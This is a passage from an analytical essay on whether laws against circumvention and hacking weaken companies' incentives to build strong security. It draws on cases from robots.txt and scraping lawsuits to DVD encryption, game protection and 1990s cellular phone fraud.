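A robots.txt file lists the areas of a website that automated crawlers shouldn't visit, but a crawler obeys it only if its operator has programmed it to. Ziff Davis, a publisher, claimed that OpenAI had reconfigured its crawler to ignore these files. Judge Stein dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025, comparing the files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025). He also found that disregarding the instructions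 wasn't circumvention, according to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) on Barry Sookman's blog. Three days later, Stein refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim to add that all reputable operators comply by default, saying this didn't turn a request into a control.

Burk (2005), in *Legal and technical standards in digital rights management technology*, observed that a locked door keeps people out whether or not a law forbids them to enter. A robots.txt file, by contrast, does nothing to stop a crawler whose operator ignores it. If Section 1201 covered such files, a website could have the law's protection without any technical safeguard, and the law could crowd out technical safeguards entirely. As things stand, a publisher that wants protection under Section 1201 has to build something that blocks crawlers.

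Courts haven't settled whether YouTube's "rolling cipher" qualifies for legal protection. The cipher is meant to stop outside programs from downloading video and audio files, but anyone with a browser can watch the videos. Yout, a site for saving YouTube videos, sued the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) to have its service declared lawful. It lost in 2022 (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). On appeal, Yout argues that freely viewable videos have no access control, and the RIAA replies that the right to watch a stream doesn't include the right to download the file. The appeal was still undecided in spring 2026, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*.

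In April 2026 another judge put off the same question. Record companies accuse Udio, an AI music generator, of using yt-dlp, a ready-made downloading tool, to get past YouTube's cipher and take recordings to train its models. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2026) let the claim go ahead, but held that the complaint didn't explain the cipher's workings well enough to classify it. How easily people could get such a tool played no part in his reasoning, though it would have mattered to the Helsinki District Court.

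Two courts also reached different results about SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025 to keep bots out of its search results. SearchGuard sends a challenge, a small piece of code, to browsers it doesn't recognise. An ordinary browser runs the code and answers without the user noticing, but most bots fail. SerpApi, which sells search results, allegedly disguises its queries as human ones and shares each solved challenge with machines that didn't solve it.

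In July 2026 a judge in California dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi, PPC Land reported in *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). She accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, but Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and many search results contain none. Some results include licensed images, but Google hadn't shown that SearchGuard operated with the image owners' authority. Google amended its complaint, and the judge dismissed it again on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until November 30 to try again; otherwise the case would end for good, Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*.

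Reddit, whose users' posts appear in those search results, did better in New York. It sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI company that allegedly used SerpApi's tool, and in summer 2026 the court let most of the case proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises the ruling. The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any human can read, but the court compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that lets residents into a house and keeps other visitors out. Reddit had also described its agreement with Google in enough detail to make it plausible that Reddit had authorised the protection.

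Neither result depended on how good SearchGuard was. Google said the system had taken tens of thousands of person-hours and millions of dollars to build, according to Novaknown, but that didn't help its case in California. Reddit's case in New York didn't suffer even though SerpApi allegedly got past the system quickly.

Google's complaint listed the expense of building stronger protections among its harms, and legal protection might displace that spending. Google seems to have kept building them, though. PPC Land reported that in 2025, before it sued, Google blocked another firm's workaround within five days. After the November ruling, Schwartz wrote that Google was doing a good job of stopping many scrapers by other means. One company's behaviour is limited evidence, especially since Google was strengthening its defences both before and after the courts ruled.

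### What counts as a gate

The CFAA punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or who exceed the access they have. It doesn't define an effective safeguard. The Supreme Court came closest to defining one in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Court overturned his conviction because the CFAA doesn't cover people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

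The majority described the question as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or can't enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. If the gate is up, the person's motive for going in doesn't matter. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or can also be a contract or a written policy.

Whether the CFAA crowds out technical safeguards depends heavily on that footnote. If only technical gates count, a company has to build one before it can call on the CFAA, but if a written policy also counts, it can get the same protection by adding a sentence to its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, leaned towards requiring a technical gate in hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022). It reasoned that a website open to the public has no gates, so scraping it probably isn't access without authorisation. The court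 left open what an owner must do when a site isn't public.

Even if courts come to require a technical gate, nothing in Van Buren concerns how strong it has to be. Presumably, a company that sets its password to "password" has a gate, and someone who guesses the password has gone through it without permission.

### Reasonable measures

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and it has economic value because others don't know it. An owner who neglects security can therefore lose even against someone who behaved badly. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Yellowfin Yachts, a boat builder, over customer information that a departing executive had allegedly taken. The company had encouraged him to keep the information on his own phone and laptop and had given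 him no instructions for securing it.

A measure can be "reasonable" even if it fails. In 1970 a federal appeals court let DuPont proceed with its suit against two photographers who had photographed its half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane. A roof over the construction site would have hidden DuPont's process, but the court thought it too expensive to require. In Rockwell v. DEV (1991), a case about drawings of printing-press parts, Judge Richard Posner said that whether precautions were reasonable depended on their costs and benefits. More security would have cost Rockwell money and made it harder for its engineers and suppliers to work. Posner left it to a jury to decide whether the company had done enough.

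Trade secret law also lets a competitor buy a product and take it apart to learn how it works. A company whose secret is easy to discover this way has to hide it better or accept that rivals will find it. Section 1201, by contrast, can make similar tinkering illegal if it involves breaking a lock, even a weak one.

Some laws, at the other extreme, require no safeguard. Dusollier found that laws against intercepting telecommunications generally covered unencrypted messages as well as encrypted ones, with the Swiss penal code as the exception. The table ranks the regimes from least to most demanding.

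| Law | What the owner needs | Does a weak safeguard lose protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Most interception laws | No safeguard | No |
| CFAA | A closed gate, which might be only a written policy | No |
| Section 1201 | A working control, with no open way around it | No |
| EU Article 6(3) | A control that "achieves the protection objective" | Possibly on the wording, but not under the Finnish appeal ruling |
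| Trade secret law | Reasonable measures, given their cost and the secret's value | Yes |

It's hard to say how much the condition in trade secret law adds to security spending, because the owner of a valuable secret bears most of the loss if it leaks and would guard it anyway. The owner's share of the loss also makes the condition fair, since the company that skimped on security is the one that goes without a remedy. In interception law, the victim is a caller who didn't design the telephone network. Withdrawing protection because the network was insecure would punish the caller for the phone company's choice. A legislature that wants to protect only strong safeguards would have the same problem wherever the maker of the safeguard isn't the main victim.

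## Did copy protection get weaker once breaking it was a crime?

Section 1201 protects a weak cipher as fully as a strong one, so it could reduce the incentive to make copy protection robust. But film studios have a reason to keep spending on protection regardless of the law, because they bear most of the loss when people copy films instead of buying them.

Congress passed Section 1201 in October 1998, so a system that companies had already chosen by then isn't evidence that the law made them spend less.

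### DVD encryption came before the law

Two Japanese electronics companies, Matsushita and Toshiba, presented the Content Scramble System (CSS) to the film studios in 1996. The studios adopted it, and DVDs went on sale in early 1997. CSS encrypts the film, and every licensed player holds secret keys for unlocking it. Each disc carries 400 copies of its own decryption key, each locked with a different player key. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, pointed out that anyone who extracts the key from one player can decrypt every DVD.

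The 40-bit keys allowed only about a trillion possibilities. A computer built to break codes could defeat a system with keys that short in about a second, according to *Blame US Regs for DVD Hack* (1999). The designers also kept the cipher secret, so outside experts couldn't look for flaws before the discs went on sale. Schneier called the result "embarrassingly weak".

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms worked out the cipher and its keys by studying a licensed player. They used this information to write DeCSS, the program at issue in the Reimerdes case. Others soon found that a few days of computing would reveal all the player keys. The studios could have stopped supporting a single leaked key on new discs, but dropping every key would have left existing players unable to play new films.

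The law can't have caused any of this, because Congress passed it two years after the studios chose CSS. But the studios may have expected such a law. The Clinton administration proposed a ban on circumvention tools in 1995, and when the studios began planning their response to DVD piracy that winter, they discussed legislation as well as technology. Another possible explanation for the short key is American export controls, which restricted strong encryption at the time. Critics quoted in *Blame US Regs for DVD Hack* blamed these controls, but Schneier couldn't see why the security agencies would care about encrypted films.

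A longer key probably wouldn't have kept CSS from being broken. A computer that plays a DVD has to hold both the key and the decrypted film in its memory, where a good programmer can find them. The companies that wrote DVD software were supposed to disguise this part of their programs, but Schneier thought such disguises delayed attackers by only a couple of weeks. These companies also had little to lose if a film leaked, since the studios bore the loss. The studios tried to solve that problem by putting strict security requirements in the licence for making players.

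At first the break seems to have done the studios little damage. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, noted that DVD sales remained very strong and the studios in the Reimerdes case couldn't identify any infringement that resulted from DeCSS. Copying a film was still tedious. The studios' expert needed 10 to 20 hours just to match the sound to the picture after compressing a film to a convenient size.

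### What came after the law

Section 1201 was already in force when the studios chose their next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which reached the market in 2006. AACS protects Blu-ray discs and also protected the rival HD-DVD format. It uses a published cipher with 128-bit keys, and its designers planned for leaks.

*AACS* (2007), part of a series from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how the AACS copy-protection system is meant to deal with leaked keys. An attacker takes a player apart and extracts its keys, which work on any disc that the player can play. The central authority behind AACS then blacklists those keys so they won't open new discs. But the authority first has to find out which keys have leaked, and it can't protect discs already sold.

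The value of blacklisting depends on how long attackers take to compromise a player. A model on the centre's blog, Freedom to Tinker, compares that time with the commercial lifetime of a disc. If it is much longer, the studio makes most of its money before anyone can copy the disc. The blog's guess was that attackers would need weeks while discs would sell for months, so the protection would usually fail too early.

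Events in 2007 supported the guess. In February, someone using the name Arnezami published a key that apparently opened every existing disc. The authority issued an update, and attackers had broken that too by mid-May, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007). AACS also included a way to trace which player had leaked its keys, but another post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series described a slow start to its use.

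The studios bought a much more robust system after the law than they had before it, which counts against the view that legal protection makes companies stop trying, although leaving the tracing feature idle might be a sign of complacency. They might have bought an even stronger system without the law. The improvement could also be explained entirely by the recent failure of CSS.

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Intel developed it and published the first specification in 2000, after the law, although some of the design work may be older. The keys in all licensed devices come from a single master key. According to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*, news spread on 14 September 2010 that somebody had posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed two days later that it was real. Anyone who has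 the master key can generate as many new device keys as they like, so blacklisting keys doesn't help much.

Intel maintained that HDCP would remain effective. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that several hundred licensees would keep using it and that, if a circumvention device appeared, "there are legal remedies, particularly under the DMCA". Companies are rarely this open about relying on the law after a safeguard has failed. Intel had less reason to worry than studios and broadcasters, who would bear most of the loss from copied video. But it might have given the same answer even if it had spent ten times as much on the original design, because changing the master key would have cut off the televisions and players already in people's homes.

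### Threats against people who found flaws

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music industry project, invited the public to attack several watermarks it was considering for recorded music. A compliant player would look for the watermark before playing a song. SDMI offered $10,000 for each watermark defeated, but only to people who agreed to keep their method secret. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues took less than three weeks to defeat technology that the industry had spent years designing. They turned down the money so that they could publish.

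Felten and his co-authors planned to present their paper at a conference in April 2001. The RIAA wrote to Felten that presenting it could violate Section 1201, arguing that a paper explaining the flaws was a circumvention tool. It also threatened his co-authors, the conference's programme committee and all their employers. The researchers thought they would win in court but couldn't face the cost, so they withdrew the paper. In June they sued for a declaration that they could publish. Cryptographers, programmers and conference organisers told the court that the law was stifling research, according to EFF's *Felten v RIAA*. The industry then dropped its objections, and the court dismissed the case that November.

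It's hard to see this as crowding out. SDMI had legal protection and still held a public contest to find out how weak its watermarks were. It learned of the flaws before putting the watermarks into use, which Felten (2002), in *Testimony of Edward W. Felten*, said saved money. If the legal threat weakened anyone's security, it was probably that of other designers, who had to wait longer to learn from SDMI's mistakes. Samuelson and Scotchmer add that the exemption for encryption research wouldn't have covered Felten, because the watermarks didn't use encryption.

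The other famous case from 2001 seems closer to what critics of the law describe. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, wrote a program that bypassed the protection in Adobe's e-book software, and his employer, ElcomSoft, sold it over the internet. Writing such a program was apparently legal in Russia. In July the FBI arrested Sklyarov while he was in the United States for a conference. According to Samuelson and Scotchmer, Adobe had asked the Justice Department to prosecute him "instead of fixing the flaw in its software". The department dropped its case against Sklyarov in December, and a jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

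Adobe stood to gain from this approach because taxpayers would pay for the prosecution, and publishers and authors would bear most of the loss if readers copied their books. Still, the software ran on ordinary computers, so any repair might not have lasted long. The case also provides no evidence about whether Adobe's spending on security had fallen since 1998.

### Makers who kept spending

Satellite television companies had legal protection before the film studios did, because Congress had banned the sale of "black boxes" for decoding their channels. They still used technology to fight pirates. In January 2001, for example, the American broadcaster DirecTV sent out a signal that disabled large numbers of pirate viewing cards.

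In *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Metzger (2007) explains why replaceable keys suit satellite television better than discs. A broadcaster can cancel a key without ruining any stock, because all it has "in inventory" is a radio signal on its way to subscribers. It also has a continuing relationship with its customers and can send them new cards, which attackers then have to take apart quickly enough for the result to be useful. A studio that has pressed a million discs can't do anything similar.

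Console makers also kept improving their protection. A cheap chip fitted inside Sony's original PlayStation, launched in 1994, made it accept copied discs. Later consoles check for the manufacturer's digital signature before running a program, and the manufacturer can fix flaws through updates. Console makers collect a fee on each game sold, so copying costs them money directly.

At the same time, Sony was using the law against other companies. In 1999 it won an injunction under Section 1201 against the seller of Game Enhancer, an add-on that let a PlayStation run games sold for other regions. It also made Section 1201 claims against Connectix and Bleem, whose programs imitated a PlayStation on an ordinary computer. Samuelson and Scotchmer list these cases as examples of companies using the law against competitors. A company may therefore value Section 1201 for reasons largely unrelated to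 piracy, and keep building strong protection against pirates.

Games for personal computers are a harder test, because the publisher doesn't control the machine. Many publishers buy Denuvo, a system that makes a game's code difficult to analyse and alter. PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* reported that game protection had become harder to circumvent since 2012, when Section 1201 was already well over a decade old.

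The economist William Volckmann estimated what this resistance is worth. He studied 86 games that used Denuvo and came out on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games could mislead if crackers went after the most popular ones first. But according to TechSpot and heise's *Games*, Volckmann found that price, popularity, genre and user ratings didn't predict how quickly a game was cracked. He therefore treated the timing of each crack as random.

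A game whose protection fails in its first week loses about 20% of its total revenue, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss is about 5% if the crack comes after six weeks, and close to zero after twelve. So for a game that would have earned $50 million uncracked, protection that lasts six weeks instead of failing in the first is worth about $7.5 million. Across the games in the study, heise put the average revenue loss over the first twelve weeks at 15% and the median at 20%.

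Volckmann's estimates have some weaknesses. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* noted that he used user reviews and player counts to stand in for sales. The timing of cracks may also depend on something he couldn't observe, such as which games the crackers wanted to play. Every game in the study used Denuvo, so he didn't compare publishers that bought protection with those that didn't.

Still, these are large losses for an industry that already has a law against circumvention. Crackers who work anonymously, often abroad, have little reason to fear it, and if the law barely reduces attempts, publishers can't safely cut their spending on protection. Publishers do stop paying for Denuvo, but the timing depends on sales. TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix, among others, use it for the launch period and remove it months later, when the game has made most of its money. Removing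 it also pleases customers, who complain that it makes games run badly.

### How much protection was worth buying?

According to *Fair Circumvention* (Armstrong, 2008), defenders of Section 1201 usually argue that the law is necessary because sophisticated users will always find a way through technical protection.

Felten's testimony is the best-known statement of the technical half of that argument. He defined strong copy protection as protection that a moderately skilled person can't break with moderate effort, and told the Senate that many experts considered it as implausible on a personal computer as a perpetual motion machine. A PC is useful because it can copy and process any data, whatever they represent, but copy protection requires it to recognise certain data and block their processing. Felten knew of no scheme for general-purpose computers that had survived serious public scrutiny.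 He thought protection might be workable on simple machines that only play media, and a games console is closer to those than a PC is.

Felten was arguing against a proposal by some in Congress to make electronics and software companies build a standard form of copy protection into their products. If the standard failed, he warned, honest customers would put up with the inconvenience and pay more for their players, and "everyone would suffer, except the pirates". His testimony therefore doesn't support simply requiring better copy protection by law. It doesn't support Section 1201 either, which he didn't discuss.

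Denuvo suggests that Felten was a little too pessimistic. Publishers paid for it, and it has sometimes held off skilled attackers for months on ordinary PCs. No publisher expects it to last forever, but Volckmann's figures suggest that it only needs to last about three months.

Samuelson and Scotchmer agreed that some legal backing was useful but thought Section 1201 went too far. They argued that if people face the threat of prosecution for breaking even a trivial lock, the penalty will deter customers more than the lock does, so "any trivial technical measure may suffice". They preferred a narrower law that would ban distributing circumvention tools but not individual acts of circumvention. The table shows how they expected the alternatives to compare.

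| | No ban | Section 1201 | Ban on distributing tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on protection | Highest | Lowest | In between |
| Incentive to improve protection | In between | Weakest | Strongest |
| Waste from the contest with attackers | Most | Least | In between |
| Price of films, music and so on | Low | High | Moderate |

This is a clear prediction of crowding out, but Samuelson and Scotchmer didn't treat all of the lost spending as a loss to society. Without a ban, a studio pays for a new lock, somebody breaks it, and the studio pays for another. Much of that money is wasted, and a law that slows this cycle saves some of it. They objected that Section 1201 goes further and discourages companies from inventing better protection. It may also keep out new suppliers, since a rival who takes apart an existing system to learn from it risks prosecution.

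They reached these rankings by reasoning, without data on spending. Much depends on how much ordinary customers fear prosecution, and Samuelson and Scotchmer conceded that there would be less to worry about if courts didn't treat copying for personal use as a crime under Section 1201. Armstrong mentions an opposite effect, that the law gives publishers a reason to lock products they might otherwise have left unlocked. More products could then have locks even if the average lock became weaker.

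Park and Scotchmer (2005), in *Digital Rights Management and the Pricing of Digital Products*, worked out how much protection a seller would choose if stronger protection cost more. In their model, a customer buys a legitimate copy only if it costs no more than circumventing the protection, so the seller can charge more when the protection is harder to get around.

Their numerical example can be restated in dollars. Suppose a million people are interested in a film, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $40. If the law prevented all copying at no cost to the seller, the seller would charge $20, sell 500,000 copies and earn $10 million a year. Now suppose the seller has to rely on technology. Protection that takes $10 worth of effort to circumvent costs $0.5 million a year. The seller charges $10, sells 750,000 copies and keeps $7 million after paying for the protection.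 To charge $20, it would need protection that takes $20 worth of effort to circumvent, which would cost $8 million a year and leave only $2 million.

The seller therefore chooses the weaker protection and halves its price, and nobody bothers to circumvent it. Someone examining the lock might call it flimsy and blame the law, but the model includes no penalty for individual customers. The seller settled for a modest lock because a better one wasn't worth the money. Customers gain from this, at least while the film is under copyright, since they pay $10 instead of $20. (The comparison over a longer period is less clear, because copyright expires and a technical lock may not.)

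Park and Scotchmer assume that Section 1201 stops people from selling circumvention tools or posting the film online. If a free program let everybody copy the film without effort, the seller in their model would sell nothing, and even the $0.5 million lock would waste money. A working ban on tools can therefore lead a seller to spend more on protection, in which case law and robustness are complements. The model probably exaggerates this effect, since DVDs sold well after DeCSS appeared.

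A penalty for individual customers has a different effect. Suppose in the same example that each person who circumvents the lock also faces an expected penalty of $4. The seller keeps the same lock and raises its price from $10 to $14. Once the expected penalty reaches about $15.50, the seller does better with a token lock that costs almost nothing, because fear of the penalty alone makes people pay. Samuelson and Scotchmer were worried about this outcome, and the low legal standard for an "effective" control would allow it. But with minimum statutory damages of $200, copyright owners would have to catch and successfully sue about one circumventor in thirteen to create an expected penalty that large, and enforcement against people copying films at home has never come close to that rate.

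Weak copy protection may also have nothing to do with the law, because the seller may just be trying not to annoy paying customers. Sundararajan (2003), in *Managing Digital Piracy*, pointed out that protection often makes the product worse for them. In 2002 Sony sold music CDs with a false data track meant to stop computers from playing them. Many of the discs also failed in ordinary players, and people could defeat the protection by blacking out the outer edge with a marker pen. In Sundararajan's model, a seller that can charge customers different prices according to how much they use the product always does best with less protection than would put pirated copies at the greatest disadvantage.

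### No comparison without the law

Section 1201 applied to the whole American copyright industry at once, and the 1996 treaties behind it required other countries to pass similar laws, so there is no comparable group of film studios that operated without one. Computers also became faster after 1998, broadband made large files easy to share, and much film and music moved from discs to streaming. Any of these changes could have affected how much companies spent on protection. Makers went on improving copy protection after the law passed, but we can't tell from this history whether they would have improved it faster without the law.

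The software market of the 1980s had no such law. Vault sold publishers a copy-protection system called PROLOK, and Quaid sold RAMKEY, a program that defeated it. In 1988 a federal appeals court sided with Quaid because customers could use RAMKEY to make lawful backup copies. Samuelson and Scotchmer report that competition led software publishers to abandon copy protection, partly because customers found it inconvenient. The crowding-out theory predicts that publishers with so little legal help would instead have invested heavily in stronger locks. Office software isn't a close match for films on disc, but the example makes it harder to assume that companies without legal protection would build something more robust.

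The cases also differ in who lost money when the protection failed. Satellite broadcasters, console makers and game publishers were protecting their own revenue with systems they could update or replace, and they kept spending. Intel and Adobe turned to the law over failures that would mostly have cost other companies money. This fits the earlier model, in which the maker's share of the losses can matter more than the number of attacks. But these are a small set of famous cases, and Intel had another reason to turn to the law, since its system was very hard to replace. A better test would compare what companies spent on protection before and after 1998, but they seldom publish those figures.

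## Have anti-hacking laws let companies neglect security?

American mobile phones of the 1980s and 1990s offer a cleaner test than copy protection. Weaknesses in the networks let a stranger listen to a customer's calls, or copy the identity of the customer's phone and make calls on that account. Both were crimes, but eavesdropping harmed the customers, whereas the phone companies paid for the fraudulent calls.

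### Listening to other people's calls

Commercial cellular service began in the United States in 1983. It sent calls as unencrypted analogue radio, so anyone nearby with a radio scanner could hear them. Congress made this eavesdropping a crime in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986.

Michael DeWine, a congressman from Ohio, objected at a subcommittee meeting that May, according to a radio hobbyist's account, *HR 3378 Approved by House Subcommittee*. He proposed to protect encrypted calls but let people listen to unencrypted ones, provided they didn't use or pass on what they heard. He said the Justice Department didn't intend to enforce the ban against scanner owners, and carriers would use it to promise customers privacy they didn't have. Robert Kastenmeier, the bill's sponsor, replied that encryption might cost $2,500 a phone and $164,000 a base station. The subcommittee voted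 DeWine's amendments down.

At those prices, Kastenmeier had a point. Customers who badly wanted privacy could also buy voice scramblers for their cellular phones. An appendix to the House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986) hearings listed companies that already made them. And the ban can't explain why calls were unencrypted in the first place, because the networks had been running for three years when it passed.

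Legal protection may help explain why cellular calls stayed easy to intercept. In 1992 Congress extended that protection to equipment, banning scanners that could receive cellular calls or that users could readily alter to do so. Seven years later, most cellular service was still analogue, according to the House Commerce Committee's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999). The committee had watched a demonstration of how easily people could modify an ordinary scanner to pick up calls. Such scanners cost about $200, while equipment for intercepting digital calls cost $10,000 to $30,000. The committee responded by backing a tighter ban on scanners.

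The ban on listening was nearly impossible to enforce, because a scanner only receives signals and leaves no trace. Thompson (1997), in *Cell phone snooping*, found very few prosecutions even though many scanner enthusiasts openly admitted to listening. The best-known case began in December 1996, when a Florida couple recorded a conference call among Republican leaders in Congress, including Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House. Unlike most eavesdroppers, the couple gave their tape to a congressman, and the recording reached the newspapers. They pleaded guilty, and a court fined them $500 each. Thomas Wheeler, head of the carriers' trade association (CTIA), complained to RCR Wireless, a trade publication, that "the law and its enforcement have been inadequate".

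Digital networks made casual eavesdropping much harder, but their designers set a low standard for security. In March 1997 Schneier and fellow cryptographers John Kelsey and David Wagner announced that they could break the cipher protecting the digits a caller dialled, which might include a credit card number. The attack took a few minutes on an ordinary computer, according to their *CMEA Press Release*. CTIA said the attack could take hours and that the encryption was "designed to inhibit interception by the unsophisticated", RCR Wireless reported.

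Government policy is another possible reason for the weak encryption. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* (1997), by the civil liberties group CDT, argued that export restrictions were also holding back the use of strong encryption inside the United States. The government wanted to be able to read criminals' messages, so carriers that wanted to encrypt calls properly would have faced pressure not to.

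The eavesdropping case fits the crowding-out theory only loosely, because this law deterred hardly anyone. With or without it, carriers had little reason to worry about eavesdropping, since they lost money only if customers cared enough to leave. DeWine had a different complaint, that a ban could reassure customers without protecting them. That would weaken the only pressure on carriers to improve security, although there's no evidence of how many customers knew about the ban or relied on it.

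### Cloned phones

Every analogue phone regularly broadcast two identifying numbers so that the network would know whom to bill. A thief could capture them beside a busy road and program them into another phone, called a clone. A Secret Service agent demonstrated this at a House Judiciary Committee hearing, *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997). The programming took less than 30 seconds with a box that cost about $1,000 on the street. Carriers didn't make customers pay for calls made on clones, so the carriers bore almost all of the direct loss.

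Phone cloning became a serious problem in 1990, and the industry responded quickly. CTIA set up a fraud task force that same year. The first tools flagged suspicious patterns, such as a phone that made a call in New York and another in Miami twenty minutes later. Some carriers made customers enter a PIN. Others adopted radio fingerprinting, a military technique that recognises each phone by small peculiarities in its signal. It cut cloning by up to 80% in some cities. The most powerful tool was authentication, in which the network sends the phone a new puzzle and the phone answers using a secret key that it never broadcasts. A thief who intercepts the exchange learns nothing useful. By 1997 about 30% of phones in use supported authentication.

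Losses from wireless fraud fell steeply. *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (Gregson, 1999) reports that CTIA put them at more than $800 million at the end of 1996, or 4% of revenue, and around $150 million in 1998, or less than 0.5%. *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) concludes that the carriers' technology had virtually eliminated cloning by the end of the 1990s, apparently at a reasonable cost.

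These figures are rough. A fraud manager at the carrier AirTouch put the 1998 losses at $450 million, more than twice CTIA's forecast for the year (Gregson, 1998, *Fraud Shows First Decline*). Call prices were also falling, so the same number of stolen calls produced smaller losses. About half of CTIA's figure for 1998 was subscription fraud, in which people open accounts under false names. Clarke and colleagues saw little sign that cloners had moved to other kinds of phone fraud, but some industry specialists suspected that carriers were recording subscription fraud as unpaid bills. Even so, nobody seriously disputed that cloning itself had collapsed.

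Cloning was already illegal while the carriers were building all this. The Secret Service told Congress that its arrests for wireless fraud had doubled every year since 1991, and in 1994 Congress specifically banned using or possessing cloning equipment with intent to defraud. Intent was sometimes hard to prove. A jury acquitted a Kentucky man who openly advertised clones for $150 each, because he had believed the service was legal. In April 1998 Congress removed the intent requirement for the programming equipment. But losses were already falling by then, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Wireless Telephone Protection Act* (1998) report attributed most of the decline to the industry's technology.

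The carriers put money into both law enforcement and technology. CTIA trained more than 15,000 police officers, hired private investigators and ran a 24-hour telephone line that helped police identify clones. Wheeler told Congress that the new tools were stopping amateurs but that professional cloners would fight back, and he asked for the tougher law as well. Law and robustness seem to have worked as complements here, although the industry was losing $800 million a year and may simply have been willing to try anything.

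Carriers did stop spending on fraud prevention when the remaining losses got small, much as the earlier model predicts. AirTouch's fraud manager doubted that losses would fall far below 1% of revenue, because management would lose interest. A CTIA official asked why a small carrier would deploy "$10,000 worth of equipment to fix a $2,000 problem". Not buying the equipment was sensible for the small carrier, but thieves could use a phone cloned from a big-city account on its unprotected network, leaving the big carrier with the loss. The Secret Service had also noticed cloning move from large cities to smaller markets, just as thieves in Shavell's model move from a house with bars to one without.

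The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also required manufacturers to build phones with unchangeable serial numbers, but this rule seems to have done less to prevent cloning than the carriers' own interest did. The Secret Service changed a phone's serial number in front of the subcommittee, although that phone may have been older than the rule. An FBI witness said he would like to "put the onus maybe on the manufacturers", since the technology to make phones that nobody could clone already existed.

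Cloning phones and eavesdropping on analogue calls were both crimes, but carriers spent heavily to stop cloning, which cost them money, and did little about eavesdropping, which didn't. This suggests that who lost money mattered more than whether the law punished the attacker. The comparison is imperfect, because cloning showed up on bills and eavesdropping was invisible. Radio fingerprinting also worked with phones people already owned, while encrypting calls required new ones, and the government had no objection to stopping clones. Still, the cloning case makes it hard to conclude that a criminal law on its own makes companies neglect security.

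### Does hacking law reduce attacks?

The CFAA could weaken computer security in two ways. If it reduces attacks, companies could spend less on their own security. It could also reduce the number of flaws that outsiders report, because honest researchers worry about prosecution more than criminals do.

Anti-hacking laws can crowd out companies' own security efforts only if they deter attacks, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from both the United States and other countries. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studied denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops working. It used attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. In those years, countries were starting to enforce the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that requires its members to outlaw hacking and help each other investigate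 it. Because countries joined at different times, the study could compare those that had begun enforcement with those that hadn't.

Enforcing the treaty cut attacks by at least 11.8%, but countries that enforced it while opting out of parts of the international cooperation saw no similar fall. That makes sense if attackers care about their chance of being caught, which often depends on police in different countries working together. The study also found that some attacks moved to countries that weren't enforcing the treaty, so the worldwide benefit was smaller than the benefit to the countries that joined.

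An 11.8% fall in attempts wouldn't justify cutting security spending by much. In the earlier model, a maker that bears the full loss would cut its spending by about 1% to 7%, depending on which of the three formulas describes its product. A maker that bears only a tenth of the loss would cut it by about 5% to 13%. These numbers are only a rough guide, since denial-of-service attacks don't involve breaking into anything, and a thief after bank records might respond to the law differently. But they give some idea of scale, and at most companies a change of that size would be hard to distinguish from the changes made to the security budget each year for other reasons.

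Other research suggests that deterrence is weaker or shorter-lived. In *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, Ivan Png, Chen-Yu Wang and Qiu-Hong Wang (2008) studied attacks after governments took action against hackers and found only limited evidence that enforcement reduced attacks within the same country. Attacks from other countries increased substantially after American enforcement.

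Ben Collier and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which shut down several sites at once and included arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. British police bought search advertisements telling would-be customers that such attacks were illegal, and the number of attacks there stopped growing while the campaign ran. Most customers are young and unskilled, and presumably some hadn't realised they were committing a crime.

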